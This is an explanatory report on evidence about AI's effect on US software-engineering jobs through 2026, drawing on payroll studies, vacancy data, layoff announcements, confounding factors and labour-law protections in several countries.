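Unemployment among American technology workers was 2.8% in July 2026, compared with 4.3% for the whole workforce, according to CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The report describes CompTIA's analysis of official figures; CompTIA sells IT training and certificates. The rate covers support staff and systems engineers as well as developers. These occupations lost about 26,000 jobs that month, yet unemployment fell slightly. CBINEWS infers that people who lost jobs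 found new ones quickly, but some may have left technology or stopped looking for work.

Employment in technology occupations grew again in August even though technology companies were cutting staff, according to CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026). Both can happen because banks, manufacturers and many other employers also need programmers. CompTIA (2026) reported that employers' demand for technology workers reached a three-year high in September.

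In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto used the official monthly household survey to count "coders", people in occupations where programming is an important skill. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 1% a year afterwards. Growth stopped in industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, such as contract software development, and slowed from 3.9% to 1.9% in other industries.

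Some of this slowdown came from trouble in the industries that employ coders. To remove that part, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. For example, if a software contractor with 100 employees, 40 of them coders, cuts its staff by a tenth, it should have 36 coders left. If it has only 33, something is affecting coders in particular. By this method, coder employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release. Over three years, that adds up to about 9% fewer coders than there would otherwise have been.

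The method cannot identify AI as the cause. An employer that hired too many programmers in 2021, or moved programming abroad, would also end up with a smaller share of coders.

ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the country employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, a period in which Crane and Soto's count of coders grew substantially. Crane and Soto also include groups such as web developers and database administrators, but software developers are the largest group, so the definition probably does not explain the whole difference. ADP also uses its clients' payrolls, which may not be typical of all employers.

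Vacancies have swung much more than employment. Software postings on the job site Indeed more than doubled by 2022, but by February 2025 they had fallen to about 35% below their February 2020 level, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, reports that US software postings then rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

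Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026. It also found that they made up 69.3% of all software postings in early 2026, compared with about 14% of postings in all fields. If Indeed defined seniority the same way for both figures, the recovery hardly changed the balance between senior and junior roles. Beginners gained little from it because employers were already advertising few jobs for them.

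*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026), a study of almost all US online vacancies, found that junior developer vacancies fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. This was mostly because employers asked for more experience under the same job title. For example, a company that used to ask for two years of experience from a "software engineer" might now ask for four.

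### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP's payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that remained in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks language models could help with. Software developers, accountants and customer service staff are in the most exposed group, while cleaners and warehouse labourers are in the least exposed.

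Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed groups at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those groups had grown as fast as the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

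Companies created this gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers resigned or were dismissed from AI-exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study with tentative evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates.

A simple comparison of occupations can mislead if workers exposed to AI happen to work at struggling companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared groups within the same firm. For example, a retailer might have 100 young people in exposed office jobs and 100 in its warehouses. If poor sales lead it to freeze hiring and both groups shrink to 90, the within-firm comparison shows no difference. If the warehouse group shrinks to 90 but the office group shrinks to 84, it shows a gap of about 7%.

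The study also found a 7% gap between the most and least exposed groups. The gap between the second most exposed group and the least exposed was about 10%. When the researchers kept only firms with many young workers, the gap for the most exposed group was about 5% and could have been due to chance. Earlier versions of the study put the within-firm decline at 13% and then 16%, and made it the headline result. Improvements to the data, including better matching of jobs to occupations, changed the within-firm estimates more than the simple comparison, which is now the headline result.

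The table compares the most and least exposed groups of 22- to 25-year-olds under different adjustments. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The within-firm figure comes from a separate analysis, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Adjustment | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
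| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points* |
| All three | −8 points* |
| Comparison within firms | −7% |

The adjustment for education has the largest effect, but it is hard to interpret. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figure is better. But language models may also be good at what people learn from formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

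The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in ADP's sample but only 2 points in a large official survey, which could be due to chance. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Many software engineers work in these industries, so the national figures cast less doubt on the decline there than in the economy as a whole.

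The first version of the study found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, according to Sivan, who writes a newsletter on AI. The gap across all occupations barely changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the August 2026 update, the researchers call the results descriptive patterns and say they cannot yet tell how much of these patterns AI caused.

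### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay engineers now for products that will earn money later. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to decline after the rate rise but before ChatGPT. Adjusting for interest rates does not change the Stanford gap. But the researchers' measure comes from earlier rate changes that mainly affected goods industries, so it may miss the effect on software companies that depend on investors' money.

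Companies had also hired unusually heavily in 2021 and 2022. A company that doubled its engineering team during the pandemic could stop hiring for two years without having automated anything. The earlier hiring explains the initial fall in vacancies well, but explains less of the gap that was still widening in mid-2026.

A US tax change also took effect in 2022, and companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. Under the old rule, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on American programmers would have had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, so $900,000 would have been taxable and it would have owed $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate. Congress restored the full deduction for domestic work in July 2025, which may have helped software vacancies to recover.

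Offshoring could reduce junior hiring in the United States without changing the number of junior engineers worldwide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the relative employment of young workers also fell in AI-exposed jobs that people cannot do remotely, so offshoring cannot be the only explanation for the overall gap. But software is easy to write from another country, so this result does little to rule out offshoring for engineers. The gap also remained when they left out technology jobs, so over-hiring by technology firms and the tax change did not create all of it. Either could still explain much of the fall in software employment, though.

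Westby and colleagues come closer to isolating AI's effect, because they compared junior with senior developers, whose employers faced the same interest rates and taxes. Junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones by more than in related technical occupations, and mechanical engineering showed no such relative fall. But they measured this over the 12 months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do far less of a junior developer's work than it can now. Some employers may have been anticipating better tools, while others may have cut beginners first when money was short because beginners take longest to become useful.

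Several researchers have found that AI has had little effect on employment. Crane and Soto cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who found almost no effect on workers' pay or employment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, treat programming as a test case for other professions because AI's abilities are most advanced there. TPRI (2026), a technology policy group at Boston University, argues that cheaper software can increase demand enough to raise employment. For example, if AI lets one developer do the work of 1.5, employment rises by a third when demand for software doubles, but falls by a fifth when demand grows by only 20%.

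These findings are compatible with harm to beginners, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and even a steep fall in their employment has little effect on the total. AI has probably reduced junior hiring to some extent, because the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked and is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. AI is much less likely to have caused the first fall in software vacancies, which came before the tools were good enough.

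### Layoffs that employers blamed on AI

In its count of US layoff announcements, Challenger, Gray & Christmas (2026), a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, found that employers blamed AI for 54,836 planned job cuts in 2025. Employers had announced 1,170,821 cuts for all reasons by the end of November, and BenefitsPRO (2025) calculated that AI accounted for less than 5% of them. The federal government's cost-cutting programme, DOGE, accounted for more than five times as many cuts as AI.

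These counts cover every occupation. The workers Crane and Soto classify as coders make up about 3.7% of US employment, or nearly six million people. If every cut that employers blamed on AI in 2025 had fallen on a coder, about 1% of coders would have been affected.

Employers have blamed AI for job cuts more often in 2026. In March, it was the most common reason they gave, accounting for 15,341 cuts, a quarter of the month's total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Three months earlier, they had blamed AI for 142 cuts. Technology companies announced more cuts in March than any other industry. The monthly figures are erratic, since one large company can account for most of a month's cuts.

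An employer may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, because replacing staff with AI sounds more competent than admitting to hiring too many people in 2021. In Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that some industries were correcting for the pandemic hiring boom. He later said that, apart from the federal layoffs, announcements in early 2026 were closely following the pattern of 2025. If the number of layoffs hardly changed while AI became a much more common stated reason for them, some employers were probably relabelling ordinary cuts. But AI may also have replaced other causes that were fading.

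Software companies often give mixed reasons for layoffs. Coinbase's chief executive cited both a flatter structure and faster engineers when explaining its May 2026 layoffs. Amazon has cut jobs while spending heavily on AI, and a company can cut staff to pay for AI without using it to do their work. A company's later hiring can help show whether AI replaced the people it dismissed. If it attributes 100 engineering layoffs to AI but advertises 80 similar jobs in a cheaper country six months later, AI did not replace most of those engineers.

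Layoff counts also leave out the hires that companies decide not to make. Tunguz (2026), an investor in technology companies, mentions that the payments company Block cut 40% of its workforce, but argues that most companies keep their headcount flat. A team that would have added two engineers now manages with the people it has and posts no vacancies. This pattern fits the payroll records better than mass replacement does, and it means that existing engineers can keep their jobs while facing more pressure to deliver.

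### Whether AI skills protect an individual

Employers increasingly ask for AI skills. More than 47% of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which describes traditional developers as struggling to find work while those fluent in AI enjoy a "renaissance". Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the past year's increase in software postings. Axios' *The dimming job market's bright spot* (2025) had earlier reported that mentions of AI skills in job postings rose by 16% in three months, even though technology hiring was down 27% on the year.

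But a job posting that mentions AI may be for someone to build AI systems, which takes different skills from using a coding agent. According to Axios, pay for machine learning engineers, who build such systems, rose by 53% in 15 months, while pay for software engineers rose by 4%. Learning to use Claude Code does not qualify a web developer to build AI systems. Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring, because AI makes them easier to write and employers may advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

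Using AI can give an engineer an advantage over colleagues only while some of them don't use it. The popular slogan that AI will not replace developers, but a developer using AI will, depends on that advantage. A manager with ten engineers might plan to dismiss the two who produce least. One of the two may be safe if nobody else learns to use an agent well, but if all ten learn and speed up equally, the same two lose their jobs. Most professional developers now use coding agents, so ordinary use no longer distinguishes an engineer from colleagues.

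Engineers can still lose their jobs for refusing to use AI, as some at Coinbase did. The evidence therefore supports learning the tools, at least well enough to meet an employer's requirements. It gives no reason to think that an engineer who uses ten times as many tokens as a moderate user has a safer job.

Nobody seems to have tested the slogan directly. The payroll and vacancy studies compare occupations or job advertisements and do not record which individuals used AI. An employer could use its own records to compare engineers who had similar reviews and seniority before it introduced agents, and check whether those who used the agents more were less likely to lose their jobs later. If managers used a usage dashboard to decide whom to dismiss, however, heavier users would be more likely to keep their jobs even if AI did not improve their work.

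Job security is more clearly linked to experience than to AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers over 40 grew faster in occupations where people mostly use AI to learn, check or improve their work. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell most where people hand whole tasks to AI. The researchers suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge from books than knowledge from practice.

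### Seniority and region

Srinivasa Desikan, in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, argues that AI's effect on engineers depends on their place in the profession. He says the most widely read accounts come from companies selling the tools and from engineers with the most to gain. Junior developers and people who maintain old code do the work easiest to hand to an agent. He also asks who gets the time AI saves, a problem the programmer Steve Yegge calls the "AI vampire". A senior engineer who works independently can take the afternoon off, but a junior employee is likely to get another task.

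The employment data support his argument about juniors. Juniors may also have fewer chances to gain the experience that seems to protect senior engineers. Srinivasa Desikan describes a developer, Namanyay Goel, who realised during a ChatGPT outage that he had stopped reading documentation and was pasting error messages into the chatbot without working out what they meant. A beginner with this habit may never acquire the skills that a senior engineer can fall back on.

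The regional evidence is more limited. In the United States, employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but by only 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It also fell most in the states where people use Claude most. These patterns are consistent with an effect of AI, but many of the technology companies that hired most heavily during the pandemic are also in the West.

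Abroad, software's share of job postings has risen in most of the large developed economies that Indeed studied, with Germany and France as the exceptions. These figures leave out offshore centres such as Bangalore, whose engineers Srinivasa Desikan considers especially vulnerable. A hypothetical calculation supports his concern. If an American engineer costs $100 an hour and an offshore engineer $25, a client saves $7,500 by sending a 100-hour project abroad. If agents cut the project to 50 hours in either place, the saving falls to $3,750, while the work of explaining the project to a distant team may stay the same. Some clients would then keep the work at home. Others might send more abroad, because each offshore engineer could take on larger projects.

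### Unions and the law

Most American engineers work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason that is not discriminatory or otherwise illegal. Refusing to use an AI tool is usually a lawful reason. The federal WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but employers do not have to show that the layoff is necessary or that AI can do the work.

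A union contract can add protection, though few software engineers have one. In December 2023 Microsoft and the Communications Workers of America agreed on AI terms for game testers at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns. Microsoft must tell the union when AI may affect the testers' work and negotiate over the effects if the union asks, but the agreement does not guarantee their jobs.

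German law gives employees more say over usage mandates. Where staff have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. This requirement probably covers a dashboard that ranks named engineers by token use. Except in very small firms, an employer also needs a valid reason to dismiss someone who has worked there for more than six months.

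Labour authorities in Beijing published a case in December 2025 about a worker who had collected map data by hand. The company automated the work with AI and dismissed him, arguing that circumstances had changed so much that it could no longer keep to his contract. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision. Employers can still automate under the ruling, but they must address the effects on existing staff, for example by retraining them or offering them other work.

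Such protections help people who already have jobs but not graduates who are never hired, and the payroll records show that most of the change has been in hiring. Strict rules on dismissal could even make employers more hesitant to take on beginners whose work they expect to automate.

### Job security and careful work

Payroll records and job postings do not measure how carefully engineers check their code. Weak hiring could still matter, because an engineer who expects to find another job within a month can more easily refuse to release untested software than one who expects to search for a year. Engineers could therefore become more compliant even at companies that have never announced a layoff, unless fear of blame makes them more careful.

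Researchers could test whether the job market affects engineers' quality standards by comparing teams in one company that have the same tools and deadlines but work in different cities. If software vacancies fell sharply in one city and held steady in the other, engineers in the first would have more to lose from a dismissal. A change in how long they spent on reviews, or in how often their releases failed, would be some evidence of an effect. The vacancy figures already exist, but employers hold the records of reviews and failures.
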